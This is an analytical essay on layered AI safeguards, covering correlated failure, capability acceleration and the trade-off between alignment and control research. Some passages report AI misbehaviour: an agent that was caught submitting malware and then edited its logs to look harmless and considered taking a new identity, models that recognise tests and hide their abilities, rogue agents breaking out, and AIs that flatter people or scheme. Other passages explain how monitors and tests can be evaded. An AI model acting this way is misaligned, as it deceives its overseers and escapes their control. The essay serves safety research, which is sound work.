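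The estimates in the table assume that developers use nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to work, so correlation between steps can raise the chance that they all succeed, as it does with Soares's list of requirements for survival. Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success but acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another, which could make overall success more or less likely.

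These were simple games between models from 2025 or earlier, and the models attacked because they were prompted to. The results are better evidence that the rate of decline differs between tasks than of what the rate will be for any particular task.

### Which safeguards have weakened first?

Tests seem to have weakened early. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of its May 2026 report, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems but depend on features those systems may lose. It describes models' growing ability to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour as a pressure already visible. Reasoning entirely in a model's hidden internal states would severely weaken current monitoring, but it was still only a possibility.

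By December, AISI had more evidence from its own pre-release testing of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Monitors that read a model's reasoning are more vulnerable to this change than those that watch only its actions.

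Safeguards don't always fail in this order. In OpenAI's September incident, the network restrictions failed but the monitor didn't. That failure came from a flaw in one system, however, and a well-built barrier might have held against the same model.

If tests fail first, developers may not notice when other safeguards fail, because they use tests to check them. A model that can recognise a test may hide how good it has become at evading monitors. AISI identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and warned that several could reinforce one another. It also warned that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved.

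Developers also can't be sure in advance which safeguard will fail first. Suppose the threshold estimates in the invented example, 180 for the tests and 190 for the monitor, have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The monitor then has a 24% chance of failing before the tests. If the errors are identical because both estimates rest on the same mistaken view of AI, the order stays the same. If the tests then failed at 170 instead of 180, the developer should expect the monitor to fail at 180 instead of 190.

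### How fast is capability moving?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence that the gaps may be getting shorter. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

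Part of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

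METR also guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as finding no evidence of a bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next twelve months, though METR wasn't confident about this. Acceleration could greatly reduce the time a developer has. If the pace started at 14 points a year and doubled every year, successive gaps of 10, 15 and 20 points would last about 7, 7 and 6 months, so the wider later gaps would give the developer no extra time.

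Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The company's internal index, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, however, said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors.

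These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Google's index rose about 30% faster after April, which matches the low end of METR's range and is close to the factor of 1.4 for all developers. A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out acceleration, and the two companies may also be progressing at different rates. In the invented example, the gaps would be about 7, 10 and 13 months at 1.3 times the recent pace, and about 3, 4 and 6 months at three times the recent pace.

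Progress can speed up without larger jumps between models if developers finish models more often. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At 28 points a year, a developer that finished a new model every six weeks would gain about 3 points each time, so it could test many models between one threshold and the next. Soares's leap would require a much larger gain from one model to the next.

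### Would anyone use the warning?

A developer can use a warning only after noticing it. People took at least several days, and in some cases weeks or months, to detect the unwanted behaviour in the AI hacking incidents that came to light in summer 2026, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. OpenAI's monitor was much faster in September. But some models may hide their failures. When someone pointed out that an agent in AISI's test had submitted malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking a new identity.

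A misaligned AI that planned ahead might hide its ability to beat one safeguard until it could beat them all. Even if the safeguards' thresholds were 45 points apart, the developer would see no failures until the AI reached the last one. The developer's best hope would be a less patient AI that attacked too early, or a test that measured the ability before the AI used it.

Even people with good data can disagree about whether AI has passed a threshold. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether its July models had reached its early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR published this review in November, almost four months after the date it was assessing.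 The first gap in the example would last about that long at twice the recent pace.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would know what to do with a warning. In a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI companies to OceanGate, which took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible called *Titan*. The company fitted sensors to the carbon-fibre hull and told critics that these would reveal any weakness. In 2018 its director of marine operations warned that monitoring wasn't enough because the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and *Titan* made several more deep dives before it imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

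OceanGate had eleven months between the bang and the disaster, about as long as the gaps in the example. The time didn't help because nobody there knew which readings meant danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers are in a similar position because they have no theory of how an AI's goals will change as it becomes more capable.

The comparison fits staggered failure imperfectly, because *Titan*'s hull was a single safeguard whose failure was fatal, whereas a developer with several layers of safeguards can survive the first failure and study it. AI companies have also reacted to warnings better than OceanGate did. OpenAI cancelled a release after bad test results and paused its most advanced training when a model got onto the internet. Its researchers' documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and grew much faster after the July incident.

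Those responses were strongest where the company understood the problem. The pause lasted 11 days, in which AI would gain less than half a point at the recent pace, and OpenAI used the incident to improve its containment. Engineers can close a gap in a network, but nobody knows how to make a model's reasoning trustworthy again once it has learned to think in ways people can't read, or how to repair goals that changed as it became more capable. A short pause would give researchers little time to work on these problems, and the comparison with *Titan* is much more convincing for them.

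Getting the whole industry to slow down is harder still. People would have to recognise that AI caused the harm and respond by restricting AI instead of building more of it. If an AI helped to start a pandemic, investigators might never be able to prove its role. If one attacked a power grid, governments might decide they needed stronger AI to defend the grid. People could also get used to a long series of small incidents, so that no single one prompted action.

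After the hacking incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, The Indian Express reports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Amodei made the call on 12 September 2026, while METR was still collecting the data that led it to conclude that Anthropic's progress had doubled. METR's data end in October, too soon to show whether the call had any effect.

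Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks July's break-in at Hugging Face should already be warning enough. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later, when stopping matters most.

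How much developers would have to slow down depends on how long repairs take. Suppose the monitor in the invented example has just failed, the access limits will fail after another 15 points of progress, and a replacement monitor takes two years to build. Developers would have to hold progress to 7.5 points a year, about half the recent pace. If the pace had already doubled, they would have to cut it by almost three-quarters. Every leading developer would have to do the same, or a rival's model could pass the next threshold before the replacement is ready.

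## If safeguards are partly independent, is that enough?

Someone can accept that safeguards often fail separately and still think that layering them protects too little to justify building a very capable AI. They can argue that even a small chance of joint failure in each system adds up, because developers keep building new ones.

### Thirty generations at 1% each

Suppose each new generation of AI systems has a 1% chance of a joint failure that causes an irreversible catastrophe. Over thirty independent generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. If a developer finished a new generation every six weeks, about Anthropic's pace between July and October 2026, thirty would take three and a half years. There are also several developers, and AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, points out that society accepts the risk from all of them together. Five developers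 with thirty independent generations each would have a 78% chance of at least one catastrophe between them.

These totals are too high if safeguards improve faster than AI does. The trend in risk affects the total much more than the starting figure does. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each generation, the total over thirty generations is 9%. If it halves each time, the total is only 2%. But if AI capability improves faster than the safeguards and the risk rises by a tenth each time, it reaches 16% by the thirtieth generation and the total is 82%.

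Generations also aren't independent, because successive models share designs, safeguards and developers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole approach to safety has a flaw that creates a 10% risk of catastrophe in each generation, and no risk otherwise. The average risk in the first generation is still 1%, but the total over thirty generations is just under 10%. So correlation between safeguards raises the risk, while correlation between generations lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe. A pessimist who thinks that one deep misunderstanding will decide the outcome for every generation shouldn't also treat the thirty generations as independent.

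The danger may also end at some point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts risk only until AI surpasses top human experts, because it assumes that an AI that capable, if still under control, could help align its successors. If it couldn't, the risk would continue with more capable systems.

### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that some safety measures do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, so a fall that would have broken a few bones may kill her.

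The argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they prevent earlier ones.
- People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

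It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Only the first premise requires certainty, since the others are about expectations. The argument also doesn't apply to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't help them become more dangerous.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, while destruction requires none. They add that using AI to improve safety might keep safety and danger in balance on average, but the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse would do more damage the later it came.

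Another reply is to limit the damage when safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles and could also spread failures out in time. If harm grows with the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year five does 25 units of harm, whereas an even chance of failure in year one or year nine does 41 on average. They make an exception for measures that both prevent failures and limit their damage, like handles fixed to the rock, which make a climber less likely to fall and provide something to grab on the way down.

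The remaining reply is to judge the whole future instead of the first failure. People might learn from a failure, AI's benefits might outweigh its harms, or a later disaster might be coming anyway. If a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved, saving it is obviously right even though it makes the first attack bigger. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but doubt that anyone can be so sure of what AI will do, since an early disaster might make a later one less likely.

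Much therefore depends on how likely an early disaster is to make people stop developing dangerous AI. Suppose that without safeguards, an early AI kills 10,000 people, and there is a 10% chance that people then stop. Otherwise, a later AI kills a billion. The expected number of deaths is about 900 million. If safeguards prevent the early disaster but the later one is then certain, the expected number rises to a billion, so the safeguards do harm. But if they also cut the chance of the later disaster to 26%, the expected number falls to 260 million.

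The premise that failure is certain rules out that last case. It is reasonable for someone who expects development to continue indefinitely at a constant risk, since 300 generations with a 1% risk each have a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. It is much less reasonable if the risk falls or people stop. One reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that the main safety measure pessimists argue for is a halt, which is more like telling the climber to come down. Another found the argument excellent but noted that people are rushing ahead even without promising alignment methods. If they would go just as far without such methods, withholding them achieves nothing.

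### What extra layers cost

Safeguards can also do harm in more ordinary ways. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Delaney warns that more layers make it harder to think about the defences as a whole, which makes mistakes in the safety argument more likely. More components can interfere with one another and give an attacker more to exploit. For example, a flaw in a monitor that reads everything a model does could expose a lot of sensitive data.

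These drawbacks can outweigh the benefit of an extra layer. In the running example, with a 10% chance of a shared cause that defeats everything, three safeguards fail together 13.3% of the time. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality would lower that to 11.1%. But if the added complexity raised the chance of a shared cause from 10% to 13%, all four would fail together 14.1% of the time, more often than the original three.

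Money and staff are limited too. A commenter on Delaney's post, zeshen, had never heard safety engineers describe defence in depth as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. Engineers add barriers because even a good one can fail, which doesn't justify weakening any of them. Delaney replied that somebody with a fixed budget still has to choose. Both are right, but a developer who takes money and staff from the best of three layers to add a fourth could easily end up less safe.

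False confidence may do more harm than any of this. Suppose a developer with one safeguard that fails 40% of the time would build only one dangerous system. With three safeguards and a 13.3% chance that all fail together, the developer feels safe enough to build four. If the systems' risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 44%, slightly higher than the 40% for a single system with one safeguard.

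Developers can also overestimate their protection by treating two requirements as if meeting either were enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model couldn't cause severe harm if it lacked either stealth or awareness of its situation. The reviewers objected that a model with only one of these abilities could still do severe harm, so the developer had to show that it lacked both. If there is a 90% chance that the model lacks each ability, and the two are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 99%, but the chance that it lacks both is only 81%.

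### What delay and detection can buy

The usual defence of imperfect safeguards is that they give us time to find better ones, but time alone isn't enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing AI progress so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the risk of advancing to a stronger model from the risk of having a model of a given ability in the world, which builds up every month. Slowing down leaves the first risk unchanged and adds months of the second, so it would increase the total risk if nobody learned anything in the meantime. Safety research can more than offset this increase because what developers learn protects every later model.

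Gan's example starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month sprint from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. That figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the developer first put all its computing power into safety research, then made the same advance while using its spare computing power for safety, the chance could fall to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This is a large reduction in risk for a modest loss, but it depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured in these terms.

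The necessary delay may also be much longer than those proposed. Gan calculates that the developer would need at least 17 months of research to reduce the final model's risk to roughly 1% a month, even if it devoted all its computing power to safety. Amodei has since proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

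An imperfect layer can also help by revealing an attempt it might not have stopped. Suppose each generation of AI systems has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 9% chance of making an attempt that fails and is discovered. If people stop building after the first such attempt, the chance of catastrophe over thirty generations falls from 26% to just under 10%. If they keep building, it stays at 26%, so the benefit depends on whether people heed the warning.

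Whether partly independent safeguards are enough also depends on what an AI keeps after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps that an AI must complete in order. Testers give it ten tries at each step, and it fails every time. If every failure in real use sent the AI back to the beginning, this record would support a claim that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts was at most 1%. If it kept its progress, the same record would support that claim for only 10 attempts. A developer who catches an AI with a stolen password should therefore change the password and look for anything else the AI left behind, so that the next attempt has to start from the beginning.

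### How low would the risk have to be?

In aviation, nuclear power, food and medicine, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that their products meet the standard, according to CFG, a European think tank. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In UK nuclear power, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. US reactor designers must also show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years, as *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes, and such damage need not kill anyone.

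The suggested limits for AI are far looser. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rule requiring each company to incur less than 1% existential risk a month. A company at that limit would reach a cumulative risk of 26% in thirty months.

The table converts these figures to a common scale, assuming a new generation of AI every six weeks. If a joint failure would kill everyone, its probability is also each person's risk of dying from it, so the UK nuclear figures apply directly.

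| Standard | Risk per year | Risk per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a month, the example for AI | 11% | 1 in 73 |
| 1% a generation, as in the repetition argument | 8% | 1 in 100 |
| UK nuclear, limit of what is tolerable | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| US aviation, for an aircraft that never lands | 1 in 114,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 8.7 million |

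Even the weaker nuclear standard would require a developer to show a joint failure rate below about 1 in 87,000 per generation. If five developers shared that limit, each would have to stay below about 1 in 430,000. The standard for AI should arguably be stricter, since regulators wrote the nuclear one for accidents that leave most people alive. Someone who expects AI to prevent many deaths might accept more risk, but 1% per generation is nearly 900 times the nuclear limit.

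The standard is much harder to meet if the safeguards are only partly independent. Three fully independent safeguards could each fail about 2.3% of the time and still all fail together only about once in 87,000 times. If 5% of each one's failures came from a cause that defeated all three, each could fail only about once in 4,300 times, roughly a hundredth as often.

As with nuclear shutdown systems, testing alone couldn't confirm such a low rate. For 95% confidence, testers would have to run about 260,000 realistic attacks on the whole stack without one succeeding, compared with about 300 for a rate of 1%. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide such questions alone. They recommend using risk targets to help set the capability level at which a developer must add safeguards, then relying mainly on that level to make decisions.

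Companies' own limits are often vague or easy to move. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a framework that promises to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining them. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds for caution, then moved them as competition grew. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model after testers told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. A nuclear regulator would normally treat that answer as a reason to refuse a licence.

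Since tests can't establish how often the layers fail together, a developer would also need a convincing argument that no shared cause is likely to defeat them all. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists objections to a safety case that relied on four properties being "jointly sufficient" for control. One objection, which was still open, was that the four properties are jointly sufficient only if they have no failure mode in common.

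## How should beliefs about correlation divide effort between alignment and control?

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between making an AI less likely to want to cause harm and making it less able to cause it. The choice depends partly on how often control fails when alignment has failed.

Suppose alignment fails 30% of the time, and control fails 50% of the time when alignment has failed. The chance of joint failure is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If researchers cut alignment's failure rate by ten points, to 20%, the chance of joint failure falls by 5 points, to 10%. If they instead cut control's failure rate in those cases by ten points, to 40%, it falls by 3 points, to 12%.

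Someone who believes in strong dependence might think that control fails 95% of the time when alignment has failed. If alignment fails 30% of the time, the joint failure rate is then 28.5%. Cutting alignment's failure rate by ten points now lowers the joint rate by 9.5 points, while cutting control's by ten points still lowers it by 3.

Strong dependence therefore makes better alignment worth more, because control is less likely to work when alignment fails. It doesn't make a ten-point improvement in control worth less, since control still matters in the same 30% of cases. But to achieve the same benefit as the alignment researchers, the control researchers would have to cut their failure rate by about 17 points in the first case and 32 in the second.

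The two reductions also overlap. In the first case, making both cuts lowers the risk by 7 points instead of 8, because control is needed less often when alignment fails less often.

### What the same effort might buy

Cutting the failure rate of alignment by ten percentage points may take much more effort than cutting that of control by the same amount, or much less. Nobody has measured how much a year of research changes either rate. The table shows the savings, in percentage points, under three assumptions about what the same effort would achieve in each field.

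| What the effort achieves | Spent on alignment, if control fails 50% of the time | Spent on control, if it fails 50% | Spent on alignment, if control fails 95% | Spent on control, if it fails 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the failure rate by ten points | 5 | 3 | 9.5 | 3 |
| Halves the failure rate | 7.5 | 7.5 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Doubles the odds of success | 6.2 | 5 | 11.7 | 1.4 |

Beliefs about dependence shouldn't affect the choice if effort halves failure rates, but they matter a great deal if effort doubles the odds of success. In that case, alignment's advantage grows from about a quarter to more than eightfold as the assumed dependence rises. Halving looks unrealistic when control fails 95% of the time, because control's success rate would have to rise from 5% to more than 50%.

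Control may be cheaper to improve than alignment for now. John Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) quotes advocates of control who think that laboratories could meet their standard for early, useful AIs without a fundamental breakthrough. If the money that cuts alignment's failure rate by 5 points could cut control's by 20, spending it on control would save 6 points in both cases, while spending it on alignment would save 2.5 or 4.75.

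Against a very capable system, however, control might not improve no matter how much money is spent on it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that control fails 50% of the time and can improve by ten points, or that it fails 95% of the time and can't improve at all. They should expect work on control to lower the chance that alignment and control both fail by 1.5 points, and a ten-point improvement in alignment to lower it by 7.25.

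### Choosing techniques that fail differently

Control might fail often because it is weak, or because whatever defeats alignment also defeats control. In the original example, suppose that 10 percentage points of the 30% chance of alignment failure come from a flawed AI model that both graded the training and monitors the result. Control always fails in those cases. In the other 20 points, control fails a quarter of the time, so the chance of joint failure is still 15%.

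Fixing the flawed grader would also fix the monitor, reducing joint failure by 10 percentage points. Preventing 10 points of other alignment failures would reduce it by only 2.5, because control would have caught most of them. If nobody can fix the grader but the developer can find a monitor without the same flaw, control might fail a quarter of the time, whichever alignment failure occurs. Joint failure would then fall to 7.5%, although the AI would be no better aligned. These differences are larger than the one between alignment and control in the original calculation, so a funder may gain more by asking which failures a project would prevent than which field it belongs to.

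Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour a technique whose failures differ from those of the others, even if it fails more often. Suppose a developer's existing technique fails 20% of the time. One candidate also fails 20% of the time, but it fails in 80% of the cases where the existing technique does, so both fail 16% of the time. A second candidate fails 50% of the time, but independently of the existing technique, so both fail only 10% of the time, which makes it the better addition even though it is less reliable.

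The advice has a limit, since an independent technique that fails 99% of the time would lower joint failure only from 20% to 19.8%. It is also compatible with work on shared weaknesses. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques, six of which are prone to dangerous generalisation, and they call this one of the most pressing research areas. They would also keep some methods in reserve. For example, if AIs trained in the usual way began to resist shutdown, a developer could switch to a method designed to prevent that.

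Control measures seem to be good candidates under the same rule. The comparison leaves them out, though, and nobody has worked out how often they fail in the same cases as alignment techniques.

### Wentworth's objection to control

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, would object to much control research even if control worked well, because he expects most of the danger to come after the stage it addresses. He imagines two stages of AI development. Early transformative AI, at roughly human level, can greatly speed up research. Superintelligence comes later, and will probably kill or permanently disempower people unless someone first solves some hard alignment problems. In his view, control research deals only with scheming, in which an AI deliberately and secretly works against its developers, and only in the early stage. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that an early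 AI schemes successfully.

He thinks the typical path to disaster doesn't involve a scheming AI. A laboratory asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The researchers can't safely test the answer on a real superintelligence, and they have spent their careers on weaker systems, so they don't notice the mistake and go ahead.

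Wentworth describes several variations. A flattering AI may find clever arguments for the team's favourite idea. If the researchers ask it to criticise its own proposal, it may reassure them with reasoning that has a fatal gap, since an argument that convinces a particular group of people is easier to find than a correct solution. The researchers may establish that the AI isn't scheming but wrongly conclude from this that its answer is right. Adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't remove the problem, because each generation of AI would have to help align the next.

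The calculation at the start of the section omits this route to disaster. It assumes that alignment and control protect against the same early catastrophe and that either one is enough to prevent it. But people have to survive both stages. If the early risk is 15% and the later risk is 50%, their chance of survival is 0.85 × 0.5, or 42.5%. Cutting control's failure rate by ten points raises it to 44%. Cutting the later risk by ten points raises it to 51%. Control would match that only if it also lowered the later risk by about 8 points, perhaps by making the early AI's research more trustworthy.

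One commenter tried to answer Wentworth with numbers. They put the early risk at 10% and the later risk at 99%, and assumed that a billion dollars would cut the early risk to 5% if spent on control, or the later risk to 98% if spent on alignment. The chance of survival would then rise from 0.9% to 0.95% with the money for control, or to 1.8% with the money for alignment. The commenter concluded that both were well worth billions. That may be true, but the alignment money raises the chance of survival by 18 times as much, so these figures support Wentworth's position for anyone who can't afford both.

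### Would control help with the later stage?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which pioneered control research, called Wentworth's post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but was unconvinced that control should therefore get less than about 20% of safety research. He thought that preventing early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was robustly good. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, and thought slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were producing it on purpose. He admitted that he had no detailed quantitative case, which would require, among other things, forecasting how AI development would go after an escape.

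Wentworth replied about eight months later that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but hadn't debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early AIs to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth had suggested earlier that reading an AI's reasoning might still work well enough at that stage. AISI's finding that AI agents are becoming harder to monitor counts against that suggestion, though it doesn't show that early AIs will scheme.

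Some defenders of control want to build AIs that are capable enough to take over safety research from people and at least as trustworthy as those people, and then leave the harder problems to these AIs. This is a more modest aim than using early AIs to align a superintelligence. Control would have to work only until the successors were ready. If safeguards fail at different levels of capability, control could be valuable during that period even if it later became useless. Delaney, in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, thinks that getting weaker AIs to "do our homework for us" is probably the main reasonable plan.

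But someone has to decide when the successors are trustworthy enough to work without control. One participant in the discussion was nervous about this because the methods most likely to justify that much trust also seemed to have the most open research questions. A developer who relied on control in the early stage would therefore still need good alignment research by the end of it.

Another commenter doubted that controlled AIs would help safety research catch up, because companies would use them just as eagerly to build superintelligence. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. A third participant pointed out that measures against sabotage speed up the race to superintelligence only to the extent that scheming AIs would have sabotaged it. That answers the objection for research aimed specifically at scheming, but not for methods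 that make honest AIs more productive.

Wentworth worries most about slop where people can't check an AI's work. A reader asked whether AIs making testable discoveries in physics or biology could also do good alignment research. Wentworth expected them to make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment. His reason was that training rewards whatever the evaluators like, and evaluators make predictable mistakes when answers are hard to verify.

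Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, is betting that more of the field's work can be made checkable. It points out that AIs can now make real progress on theory, where researchers have more ways to tell whether an answer is right than when they try to improve a test score. If this works, it would weaken Wentworth's case for pessimism about AI-assisted alignment. Some of the problem would remain because, as Dung and Mai note, a mathematical guarantee can rest on too narrow a definition of safety.

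Delaney has the more psychological worry that aligning a superintelligence may seem so hard that most people don't really try, and instead build many smaller, less important layers of defence. Each layer might be worth having, but the main problem would still be unsolved. Yet Delaney thinks it would be a big loss if everyone worked on theoretical computer science, because a variety of layers makes use of more kinds of talent. An expert in network security might contribute a lot to control but almost nothing to alignment theory. Delaney doesn't ask anyone to change what they are working on.

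### The case for stopping instead

Someone who doesn't expect alignment to be ready in time, and expects control to fail almost every time alignment does, has little reason to put effort into either. Many pessimists would prefer to stop building more capable AI. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* discusses a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that compares four possible futures and what each would need to go well. Barnett and Scher favour "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments prepare the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. According to the essay, this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways of succeeding.

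Beliefs about correlation also affect the value of a halt. If someone would otherwise certainly build the system in the original example, reducing that chance by ten points lowers the risk by a tenth, which is 1.5 points if control fails half the time and 2.85 points if it fails 95% of the time. Strong dependence raises the value of a halt by the same factor as the value of better alignment. A complete halt would remove the whole 28.5% risk for as long as it lasted, whether or not anyone knew how to improve control.

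These figures are smaller per ten points than those for alignment, so the case for a halt depends on a much larger cut and on people keeping to the halt. Dung and Mai don't call for a halt, but they agree that developers should proceed more cautiously if safety techniques share most of their failures.

It is possible to support both a pause and control. One defender of control in the discussion of Wentworth's post would support a pause and still want controlled AIs to help with research during it. Some supporters of a halt doubt this would work, because an AI able to do the hardest parts of safety research might already be too dangerous to use. In effect, they predict that control will fail before it becomes useful, which is a claim more about the strength of control than about correlation.

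### Where the money goes

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly, but published figures rarely distinguish alignment from control. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists estimates for 13 funders that total about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

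Two of Coefficient Giving's large grants give a rough idea of how funding is divided between alignment and control. Resolution received $160 million for alignment research, the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. Redwood Research, which works on control, received more than $70 million over two years. Resolution's grant is more than twice as large, but $52 million of it depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power. Without that money, the ratio is about one and a half to one. Redwood also studies alignment, including whether models fake it, and the two grants may cover different periods. Coefficient Giving explains its spending by the possibility that transformative AI will arrive soon and by its confidence in particular teams. It gives no estimate of how often control would fail after alignment had failed.

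Governments and companies also fund alignment separately. UK AISI's Alignment Project has £27 million for research and has announced its first 60 grants. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to the project.

Some funding supports the pessimists' preference. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who provides about $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities, according to Manifund. Yudkowsky and Soares are among the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new programme that expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

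Much less is public about the laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025, nearly twelve times what Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Epoch's breakdown of Anthropic's costs separates computing from staff, but not safety from other research. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that companies' investment in such roles looked negligible next to what they spent on making AI more powerful.

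Counting publications doesn't settle how labs divide their effort between alignment and control either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to sort the titles of labs' publications into safety and other work, with no separate category for control. Google DeepMind's safety share isn't directly comparable with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because it comes from an index of papers and theirs come from company blogs. Even a list of staff by team might not separate alignment from control, since *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a "Loss of Control" team at Google DeepMind that works on both control and tests of alignment.

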